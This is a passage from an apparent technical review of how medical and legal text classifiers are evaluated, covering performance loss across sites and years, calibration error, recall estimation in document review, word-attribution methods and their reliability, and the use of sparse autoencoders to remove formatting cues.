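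Dai and colleagues conclude that language models of BioMistral's size cope better with a new hospital than other types of model do. The comparison with BiGRU supports this conclusion, but the comparison with PLM-ICD does not. BioMistral scored higher than PLM-ICD in Taitung, but its score fell more in the move, by 0.16 compared with 0.105 for PLM-ICD.

*Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a BERT classifier for coding injuries fell from 89.7% to 71.3% at another centre. The paper describes this large loss as a slight decrease. By contrast, *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* found no significant loss when a BERT model for heart surgery notes was moved from the main hospital to others in the same health system, even though those hospitals performed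 a different mix of operations.

The metric that researchers report can also miss a drop in performance. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that finds self-harm cases in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The classifier is a set of decision trees, not a deep network, but the problem is the same. When they moved it from a Melbourne hospital to a regional one 150 km away, AUROC stayed at 0.99, but precision fell from 79% to 71% and recall from 79% to 73%. Fewer than 2% of the notes described self-harm, and AUROC does not reflect how rare those cases were.

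Rozova and colleagues attribute this drop to differences in language and in the cases, as more patients at the regional hospital had taken an overdose. Disputed labels are probably not the cause, because the annotators agreed closely and used the same definitions at both hospitals. Training only on the regional hospital's notes restored the original performance, but it required six years of notes, which would take an estimated 6,320 hours to label.

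### Later years, other courts and new codes

In the four years after its training data ended, the self-harm classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, stayed at 0.84. Recall dipped in early 2020, around the start of the pandemic, and then stabilised.

Legal classifiers seem less stable. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports on encoders trained on 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods and tested across them. Performance declined from one period to another, and earlier training on Swiss judgments did not prevent the decline. Encoders retrained on the periods in chronological order could keep what they had already learned, but retraining in reverse order caused severe forgetting.

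Testing a classifier on only one later period can give the wrong impression of its performance. *ChronosLex* (2024) points out that a single split by date may happen to put an unusual stretch of cases in the test set or leave it out, and so favours testing on several successive periods. In the Strasbourg forecasting study described earlier, hierarchical BERT's score on the final facts fell from 0.92 for 2019 to 0.56 for 2020.

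The labels used in medical coding also change. The American authorities revise ICD-10 every year, and the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 replaced a list of about 14,000 codes with one of about 68,000. Dai and colleagues cite American coders' reports that records took about 69% longer to code after the move. PLM-ICD has one output for each code on its training list, so its recall for a new code is zero until somebody retrains it.

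Liu and Nguyen's network instead compares each note with the written description of each code, so it can handle both ICD-9 and ICD-10 and learn from old notes with ICD-9 codes. Adding those notes raised micro-F1 on the rarest ICD-10 codes from 8.4% to 10.7%. This is a 27% relative improvement, as Liu and Nguyen report, but the network still gets most of these codes wrong.

### Stated confidence

A classifier that makes errors is easier to use safely if its scores show which answers are doubtful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the truth on average. To calculate it, researchers sort the documents into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of documents that are actually positive, and weight each gap by the size of the bin:

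ECE = Σ (documents in bin / all documents) × |share positive − average score|

Suppose a model gives 100 notes a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are positive, for a gap of 0.2. It gives another 900 notes a score of 0.1, and 45 of them (5%) are positive, for a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065, which looks small even though the model is badly overconfident about the notes it flags.

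The result also depends on which version of the formula researchers use. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) uses another common version, which compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is right. A score of 0.1 then means 90% confidence in "negative", so all 1,000 notes go into one bin. The model is right about 70 + 855 = 925 of them, or 92.5%, and the ECE is only 0.025, because overconfidence about positives partly cancels underconfidence about negatives.

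A model can be perfectly calibrated while relying on a misleading cue. In the Strasbourg training data, about 80% of cases containing the word "represented" were non-violations, compared with about 28% of the rest. A program that checked only for this word, and gave an 80% probability of non-violation if it was present and 28% if it was absent, would have an ECE of essentially zero on the training data. It would become miscalibrated only on documents where the word was no longer associated with the outcome in the same way.

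Bihani and Rayz found something similar in trained networks. They tested five pretrained language models, including BERT, on eight general tasks, none of them legal or medical. On sorting news stories by topic, BERT had an ECE of 0.01, yet 97% of its predictions relied on what they class as shortcuts. Their broad definition includes any word that is both influential in the prediction and strongly associated with the label, so "awesome" in a positive review would qualify. They also claim that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the pattern is not consistent across tasks. On hate speech, over 90% of predictions relied on shortcuts, although the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Their results do support the narrower point that a low ECE does not rule out shortcuts.

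Calibration can also change when a model moves, and not always in step with its other errors. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) compares a clinical language model across hospitals. At the hospital where it did best, its AUROC was 0.746 and its ECE 0.21. At the worst, the AUROC was 0.512, hardly better than guessing, and the ECE was 0.42. The self-harm classifier, by contrast, remained well calibrated at the regional hospital even as its precision and recall fell. A hospital therefore has to check both on its own notes. (A later section covers whether suppressing formatting artefacts inside a network improves calibration.)

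### Changing the prompt or the random seed

A small change in the prompt can change the codes a model assigns to the same notes. Yock and colleagues removed one instruction from their prompt, the one to add codes for an injury's external cause. On common codes in the injury notes, GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.091, while that of Opus 4.6 hardly changed (0.318 and 0.316). The sample was small and the intervals for GPT-5.2 just overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a hospital that changed models and kept its old prompt could easily have a similar problem.

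Trained encoders also vary between runs, because training starts from random values. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) notes that PLM-ICD did much worse than in published results and that others had found its training unstable. The researchers left it out of their comparison to avoid searching for a favourable random seed.

The usual error margins do not include this variation between runs. Yock and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the notes, which measures how much a score depends on the choice of notes but not how much it would change if the same model coded the same notes again. If a model assigns a code to a note in 70% of runs, two runs will disagree about that code 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but anyone who relies on a single run cannot see this.

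### Estimating what a document review missed

A litigation team does not even know how many responsive documents its classifier missed. In the earlier example, the model flagged 8,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers who read those 8,000 found 4,000 responsive. The 92,000 unflagged documents contain another 1,000 responsive ones, but nobody has read them. The team can estimate this number by reading a random sample of the unflagged documents, a check lawyers call an elusion test.

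Suppose the team reads 1,000 discarded documents and finds 11 responsive ones. That is 1.1% of the sample, which implies 0.011 × 92,000 = 1,012 missed documents. Estimated recall is

4,000 / (4,000 + 1,012) = 79.8%

This estimate is very close to the true 80%, but the team could not know that. With 11 documents in a sample of 1,000, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.55% to 1.96%. The team could have missed anywhere from about 500 to 1,800 documents, and recall could be between about 69% and 89%. If the team read 4,000 documents and found 44, the estimate would be the same, but the recall interval would narrow to roughly 75% to 84%.

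The 1.1% alone can mislead, because it looks excellent even though the model missed a fifth of the responsive documents. If only 500 of the 100,000 documents were responsive and a model flagged none of them, the discarded set would be 0.5% responsive, but recall would be zero. The other side in a lawsuit should therefore ask for the estimated recall and its interval.

The estimate also depends on the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer overlooks 3 of the 11 responsive documents in the sample, the team will estimate 736 missed documents and a recall of about 84%. A careless reviewer therefore makes the classifier look better. Because the sample contains so few responsive documents, a disagreement over two or three of them changes the estimated recall by several percentage points.

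## How word highlights are computed and when they can be trusted

Error counts do not show which words led a classifier to its label. The many attribution methods are meant to identify these words, but they can disagree completely. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four of them to one BERT prediction about a film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and another put it in the middle. A developer could not have told from these highlights whether the model was relying on actors' names.

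### Six ways to score a word

Attention weights take the least extra computation to get, because the network already produces them. An attention layer combines the vectors of all the words into one, using weights that add up to 1 to set how much each vector contributes. In the police case described earlier, "Kharkiv" stood out because of its attention weight. But earlier layers have already mixed information from the surrounding words into each word's vector. In "no sign of pneumonia", the vector at "pneumonia" probably also contains information about the "no". Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a code from evidence against it.

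Gradient times input uses the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score would change if an input changed slightly. Each word enters the network as a vector, so the software multiplies every number in that vector by its gradient and adds up the results to get the word's highlight value. This takes one run forwards through the network and one backwards. The method works badly when the score has levelled off. If a note mentions pneumonia ten times and the score is already near its maximum, a slight change to any one mention barely affects the score, so all the gradients are close to zero.

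Integrated gradients was designed to fix this. The user picks a baseline *b* that stands for an absence of information, such as a document made entirely of mask tokens. The software moves from the baseline to the real document *x* in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. For input *i* and score *F*, the attribution is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the document). The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the two scores. In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps, and Bastings and colleagues tried 100 and 1,000.

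Occlusion measures each word's effect on the score without using gradients. The software removes one word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls. It then puts the word back and removes the next one.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is designed to work with any classifier, including one whose inner workings are secret. It makes thousands of copies of a document, each with a random set of words removed, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and usually only the ten or so largest are kept. Because the words are removed at random, a second run on the same document can highlight different words.

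SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the *n* words in the document, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in the set S remain. The Shapley value of word *i* is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

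where the sum covers every set S that does not contain *i*. This is the same as adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score rises when word *i* arrives. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ scores. That is 1,024 for the ten phrases per case that Chen and colleagues used, but for a Strasbourg case of 2,588 words it is a number with 780 digits. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets.

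### One function worked by hand

Suppose a classifier's score for a serious injury is

F = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₁

where x₁ is 1 if the note contains "fracture" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "open". "Fracture" is worth 2 points alone, "open" is worth nothing alone, and together they earn an extra point. A note with both words scores 3, and the baseline, a note with neither, scores 0.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, so x₁ = x₂ = α at each step. The gradient for "fracture" is x₂ + 2, or α + 2, which averages 2.5 over the path. The gradient for "open" is x₁, or α, which averages 0.5.

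Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two possible orders. If "fracture" comes first, it adds 2 and "open" then adds 1. If "open" comes first, it adds 0 and "fracture" then adds 3. The averages are again 2.5 for "fracture" and 0.5 for "open", so both methods split the extra point equally between the two words.

Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the full note, which are 3 for "fracture" and 1 for "open". Occlusion gives the same numbers, since removing "fracture" lowers the score from 3 to 0 and removing "open" lowers it from 3 to 2. The attributions add up to 4, although the score is only 3, because the point that depends on both words is counted once for each word.

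LIME's coefficients depend on how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed. They are 2.67 and 0.67 if each missing word halves the weight, and 2.5 and 0.5 if all copies count equally.

| Method | "fracture" | "open" | Sum | Runs of the network for a 2,588-word case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 forwards, 1 backwards |
| Integrated gradients | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 100 to 1,000 of each |
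| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2,589 |
| LIME (weight halves) | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | often 5,000 or more |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2²⁵⁸⁸ if exact |

Attributions that add up to the right total can still divide it in different ways. For F = x₁·x₂² at the same point, integrated gradients gives 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Both are valid because the two methods define contribution slightly differently, but a lawyer looking at a highlighted word can't tell from the highlight which definition the software used.

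Running the model many times can make an explanation slow. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a set of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies of the text, but a large image network took about ten minutes per prediction. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) rule out LIME and the usual version of SHAP for ICD coding because they need too much computing, so researchers in that field mostly use gradients and attention.

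### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the practice, common for some years, of presenting attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on several tasks, including finding diabetes and anaemia in MIMIC notes, and ran two kinds of experiment.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with occlusion. If all three measured importance, they should have ranked the words in a similar order, but the agreement was often weak. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in each trained network. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights for many documents. In notes about patients who had diabetes,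 however, changing the attention often changed the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Suppose earlier layers have mixed the words "chest" and "pain" together, so the vectors at the two words are nearly identical. Swapping attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between them will hardly affect the score, but it will move the highlight from one word to the other.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights separately for each document, with the rest of the network frozen, so the weights did not belong to any model that training would produce. They also replaced learned attention with equal weights for every word. On some tasks this made almost no difference, so those tasks could not be used to test whether attention matters.

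In their most informative experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights from the original model to a much simpler network that reads each word without its context. The simple network did better with these weights than with equal weights, so the original weights carried information about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. On most of the tasks, the weights from those models helped the simple network less.

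The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that very different highlights can be compatible with the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights a model learns are not arbitrary. Neither result justifies concluding from a high attention weight on "Kharkiv" that the model relied on the word. To test that, one can replace the name and see whether the score changes.

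### Deleting words to test a highlight

Two common measures of faithfulness are built on that idea. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) used them in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers:

comprehensiveness = F(document) − F(document without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = F(document) − F(highlighted words alone)

Removing the words in a faithful highlight should lower the score substantially, giving high comprehensiveness, and keeping only those words should barely change the score, giving sufficiency close to zero. Suppose the police case scores 0.71. If the score drops to 0.30 without the highlighted paragraphs, comprehensiveness is 0.41. If the highlighted paragraphs alone score 0.66, sufficiency is 0.05.

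A good highlight can fail a deletion test when the document repeats the highlighted word. If a discharge summary mentions hypertension in four places and the highlight covers one of them, deleting that mention may leave the model's score unchanged and comprehensiveness near zero, even though the model relies on the word.

More fundamentally, deleting words produces text unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the deleted words mattered, or only because the network reacts unpredictably to broken sentences. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they compute their attributions from such texts.

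Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME's word highlights on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They trained an encoder on 467 summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they took LIME's ten top words and deleted them one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually reduced the model's confidence much more sharply than deleting random words did. Deletions after the third or fourth had little further effect. LIME's list therefore included the words that mattered most, but also several unimportant ones that a reader would have taken seriously.

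Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and had LIME produce 500 copies with words deleted. One copy began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease", and the model gave it a 0.778 probability of a long stay. Of the 500 copies, 86 (17.2%) scored above 0.75. They see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that delete words. However, a high score for an incomplete note is not necessarily a mistake, since the remaining words may be the ones the model uses. The model was also trained only on kidney-stone patients, so even the complete note was unlike its training data. The experiment does show that LIME fits its linear model to scores that nobody can check, because a note with missing words has no correct length of stay.

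Miok and colleagues were also troubled that LIME often highlighted underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". When they filtered these out, the most frequent words included "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", which look more sensible. But the underscores in MIMIC-IV stand for deleted names and, as an earlier section explained, might predict an outcome. If the model does rely on them, LIME was right to highlight them, and filtering them out made the list look more plausible while hiding a problem with the model.

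### ICD codes and the evidence coders mark

Deletion tests measure faithfulness, but measuring plausibility requires people to mark the right evidence, which is expensive for long medical records. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders assigned ICD codes to 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and marked the words that justified each code. They marked 3,934 passages, averaging about two words each, and marked only as much as they needed to justify a code, as they would at work. A second team marked all the evidence it could find in 52 of the same stays, which came to 5,563 passages.

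The coders had difficulty marking records consistently. When two of them independently marked the same three records, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the more exhaustive task, it was 0.24. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Some of the differences came from marking the same fact in different parts of the record, so a highlight can look wrong in this test because it covers a different mention of the right disease.

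Cheng and colleagues compared the coders' markings with the attention weights of a convolutional network, an older kind of network than BERT. The F1 score for individual words was 36.2, or 47.7 when the same word elsewhere in the record counted as a match. They also tested an older network called CAML, which had an average F1 of 21.4 and a standard deviation of 12.0 over three training runs. One run produced much better highlights than the other two, although only the random starting values differed.

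Next they trained the convolutional network to attend to the words the coders had marked. The word-level F1 rose to 43.0, but the F1 for codes on the validation records was 58.3 without this training and 58.1 with it. This fits Jain and Wallace's argument, since the highlights changed while the predictions stayed about as good. The new highlights are more plausible, but the test gives no reason to think they are more faithful.

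In a sample of 50 highlights, the trained network exactly matched 30 of 33 one-word passages but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It tended to highlight only part of a longer phrase, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease".

Beckh and colleagues returned to MDACE with newer models based on PLM-ICD. They computed highlights with AttInGrad, which multiplies each word's attention weight by the size of its gradient-times-input vector and had done best in earlier tests of both faithfulness and plausibility. The test set had 61 discharge summaries with 586 marked passages. In about 80% of cases, the best model highlighted at least one word that a coder had marked. Exact matches were much less common. They argue that a near miss is often good enough, because a coder only needs to find the right part of the page. When they read the complete misses, they found that about half of the highlights meant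 the same thing as the marked evidence.

The 80% should not reassure a coder very much, however. It includes codes that the model had failed to assign. For the best model, 212 of the 586 cases were of this kind, and in ordinary use nobody would see a highlight for them. It also leaves out every code that the model assigned wrongly, since nobody had marked evidence for codes that do not apply. Those are the cases in which a coder most needs a highlight to look wrong. (Coders' own ratings of highlighted evidence come in a later section.)

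Some of the mismatched highlights were words associated with the diagnosis. For shingles, a model highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, as well as the name of the disease. For high blood pressure it highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs, and for depression it highlighted "anxiety". Beckh and colleagues point out that doctors can prescribe a drug for more than one condition, so a drug should not be the main reason for assigning a code. Such highlights count as errors in a plausibility test, but they may accurately reflect what the model learned. A hospital would want to know about them, because a model that infers shingles from acyclovir could assign the shingles code to a patient who takes the drug for something else.

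### Strasbourg cases and the Court's reasoning

Santosh and colleagues had already found that the paragraphs integrated gradients ranked highest for a network on Strasbourg cases matched an expert's choices hardly better than chance. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) ran a larger comparison with two attribution methods. They trained LEGAL-BERT to classify each Convention article in each case as violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed.

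One method was integrated gradients, with the word scores summed by paragraph. The other, contrastive explanation, masks a paragraph and measures how far this shifts the part of the document's vector that distinguishes two particular labels, such as "violated" and "claimed but not violated". Lawyers usually want to know why a claim failed, not why someone made it, and the contrastive method comes closer to answering that.

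Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared the paragraph scores with the "silver" rationales, the paragraphs that the Court's reasoning refers to. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045. Results with Longformer were broadly similar.

They conclude that the model's predictions are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. That may well be true, as the model recognised only about 10% of the claims that failed. But the correlation could be near zero because the model ignores the important paragraphs, because the attribution methods misidentify what it uses, or because the silver rationales are a poor standard. A deletion test on the same cases would help to separate the first two possibilities.

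In one dispute over access to a child, the model correctly predicted that the Court would find no violation of the right to a fair trial. The paragraph with the highest contrastive score described how the father had failed to submit documents, which supports that outcome. The next paragraph described someone else's refusal to cooperate with supervised visits, which if anything supports the father. Both are relevant to the case, so a lawyer could easily accept the highlighting without noticing that the two paragraphs support opposite sides.

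The study also tried removing legal concepts from the network's internal vectors, a technique closer to those in the next section. It reports that F1 fell by at most 0.26, on the 0-to-1 scale used for this test, and that the change was not statistically significant. A fall of 0.26 would be large, so the test was probably too small to show whether the model uses the concepts.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

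Besides checking whether highlights agree with experts, a hospital might hope to use them to find a misleading cue that nobody had thought to look for.

Ribeiro and colleagues offered early evidence that highlights can help people spot a classifier's flaws. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. At that point, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME's highlights on the same pictures, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

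This is a large change, but the study had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow just from looking at the pictures again. The two errors were also strong hints, and users of a real system may not have such helpful examples.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding test. They trained networks on X-rays and pictures of dogs after adding one of three cues to the images in one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They also trained normal networks that did not rely on these cues, then compared the highlights that four gradient-based methods produced for the two kinds of network.

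When the images contained the tag, the highlights from the flawed networks usually fell on it, but they showed little sign of a problem when the tag was absent. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The highlights also often marked the tag when the network did not use it, so someone who suspected that a network relied on the tag could have found apparent confirmation even if the network was sound.

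Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some of the participants had been warned about possible misleading cues. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlights (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
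| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed classifier. Concept scores require someone to name the concepts in advance, so this method depends on already having a suspicion. The highlights were still of some use, because without a warning, people who saw them rated the flawed classifier 3 and the normal one 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. The highlights seem to have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong.

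The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different conditions. The wolf study used a cue that anyone can see and name, in pictures that contained it, and at the end the researchers asked participants what the classifier was using. Adebayo and colleagues included a cue that is hard to see and images that lacked the cue. A medical coder who reads whichever notes come up that day works in conditions closer to those of the second study.

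Both studies used images, and cues should be easier to spot in text, because a word is easier to name than a blurred background and a reader can tell at once that "represented" has nothing to do with torture. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real cue this way in a classifier trained on old internet discussions to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-back posts, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

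People with no training in machine learning could also use these highlights to improve the classifier. Workers recruited online saw ten posts at a time with the highlights and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and passed it to other workers for another round. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. But header words are easy to recognize as irrelevant, while a worker who saw "acyclovir" highlighted under shingles would probably have thought it relevant and left it in.

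Researchers can test highlights on text more strictly by planting cues, because they then know exactly which words the highlight should cover. Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another a negative one. In the second, a token affected the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. Models trained on this data were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts whose labels depended on the planted tokens. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the higher accuracy must have come from the planted tokens.

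They then checked how often each method ranked the planted tokens highest. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple did very well on BERT. Details that a user would never see, such as the choice of baseline, could make a large difference. A hospital buying software that offers explanations should therefore ask the seller for a planted-cue test on the type of model the software uses and on the hospital's own notes.

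Even a method that passes such a test can highlight a cue only in a document that contains it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study that inserted a cue into film reviews, also gives examples of highlights for reviews without the cue. LIME's top words for these include "hopes", "then" and "vampire", and those from integrated gradients include "annoy", "idiot" and "One". Some of these words are sensible and some are odd, but nobody could guess the planted cue from them.

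The more practical problem may be that few people use explanations to learn about the limits of these systems. *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, surveyed 40 papers that apply explanation methods to legal text and found that they generally do not use the explanations for this purpose.

### Cues that no word can carry

Highlights can only mark words in the document, so they cannot show misleading cues that are not words. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME works by hiding patches of the picture, so it cannot show that the model is relying on the overall colour.

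Word highlights can also miss the effect of document length, which a network could learn to use on the Strasbourg collection. Integrated gradients often compares a document with a sequence of mask tokens of the same length. Length therefore stays constant along the path between them and gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. Occlusion by deletion shortens the document by only one word at a time, so any effect of length is spread over thousands of words and looks like noise.

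Software cannot highlight a passage that is missing from the document. A network trained on the Strasbourg collection may treat the absence of the stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer as a sign of a violation. In a violation case without that sentence, the software will highlight whatever else raised the score. To find such a cue, someone has to add the sentence and see whether the prediction changes, as Santosh and colleagues did with "represented".

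Word order is also a problem for highlights. In the planted-cue test where the label depended on which of two tokens came first, a good highlight would mark both tokens but not show that their order mattered. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

An alternative is to search the documents for patterns first and then check whether the model relies on them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model read batches of training texts without their labels and propose patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. It runs the code on 5,000 training texts and keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the sample. It then edits each of these patterns out of some texts, while trying to preserve the texts' meaning,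 and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

They tried this on a general task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar encoder trained on the same data, relied on only 6. Some patterns that predicted a contradiction in the data affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a difference that counting words in the training texts could not have shown. Because the patterns are code, they could in principle count sentences or check for a missing section. But the experiments used short texts, and a language model that reads a few court cases at a time might miss a difference in length that only becomes clear across thousands of them.

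## Inspecting internal features, testing a suspected cue and removing it

Word highlights mark only the input text, so they can miss a cue that no single word carries, such as a note's layout. The vectors that a network computes for every token at every layer may still encode that cue. Researchers can try to separate it from the medical or legal content in those vectors and subtract it. They still have to show that the network used the cue and that removing it did no harm.

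### How a sparse autoencoder works

ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on hospital notes, has 12 layers, each of which represents a token as a vector of 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network must represent far more than 768 patterns and stores them as overlapping combinations of these numbers. The same number may be high for wound infections, dates and drug doses.

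A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a short list of active features. It first turns the vector *h* into a much longer list of feature activities *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

z = ReLU(A(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *A* and *D* are tables of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned constants, and each column of *D* is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

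‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

averaged over a large number of tokens. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to get by with few active features. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the *K* largest activities and sets the rest to zero.

In a small example, vectors have two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0) for line breaks, (0.6, 0.8) for kidney failure and (0, 1) for a drug. A token's vector is (5.1, 4.2). If the line-break feature has an activity of 2, the kidney feature 5 and the drug feature 0, the rebuilt vector (with *b* at zero) is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Kidney failure now has its own feature, although neither of the two original numbers stood for it.

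Without a limit on activity, such a wide layer could copy its input. The limit makes it efficient to give each recurring pattern its own feature, but those patterns need not match medical concepts. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies the technique to scans, reports and laboratory results, standard TopK autoencoders tend to learn only narrow features and miss broader concepts. A doctor looking for a "kidney disease" feature might find only a dozen features for particular kidney complaints.

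Features also come without names, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. The resulting name depends on which passages they collect. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature that a public catalogue described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it was active on heart valve replacements. They had a language model write new descriptions based on clinical text, then tested whether a model could use each description to tell passages that activated the feature from passages that did not. This test is useful because a name based only on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones.

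### Subtracting formatting from a mortality model

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on the layout of discharge notes. The classifier predicted which intensive care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They had 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, and about 1,830 of the patients (3.7%) died.

Mu and Chen trained autoencoders with 8,192 features, 64 of them active for each token, on 200,000 MIMIC notes. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the ten passages that activated each feature most, and used it to describe the feature, assign it to one of seven categories and classify it as related or unrelated to mortality. They ran this step three times and marked a feature for removal only if all three runs classed it as a formatting or de-identification artefact and as unrelated to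 mortality. Roughly half of the features that any run had classed as an artefact met this standard.

The features they marked included line breaks in lists, semicolons, tick-box notation such as "(x) yes", and the placeholders that stand for deleted names and dates. They then fine-tuned the layers above the autoencoder while subtracting these features from every token:

new h = h − Σ z_j d_j

where the sum covers the marked features and *d_j* is the direction of feature *j*. In the earlier example, subtracting the line-break feature turns (5.1, 4.2) into (3.1, 4.2). The part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, (0.1, 0.2), stays in place, so an imperfect autoencoder does not delete medical information merely by overlooking it.

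The table gives AUROC for two encoders, each with the subtraction applied at two layers. Matryoshka is a variant of the autoencoder that arranges features in nested groups, from broad to narrow. The third column gives the results of a much simpler remedy, deleting the artefacts from the text before training.

| Encoder and layer | Ordinary training | Artefacts deleted from text | Features subtracted, TopK | Features subtracted, Matryoshka |
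|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
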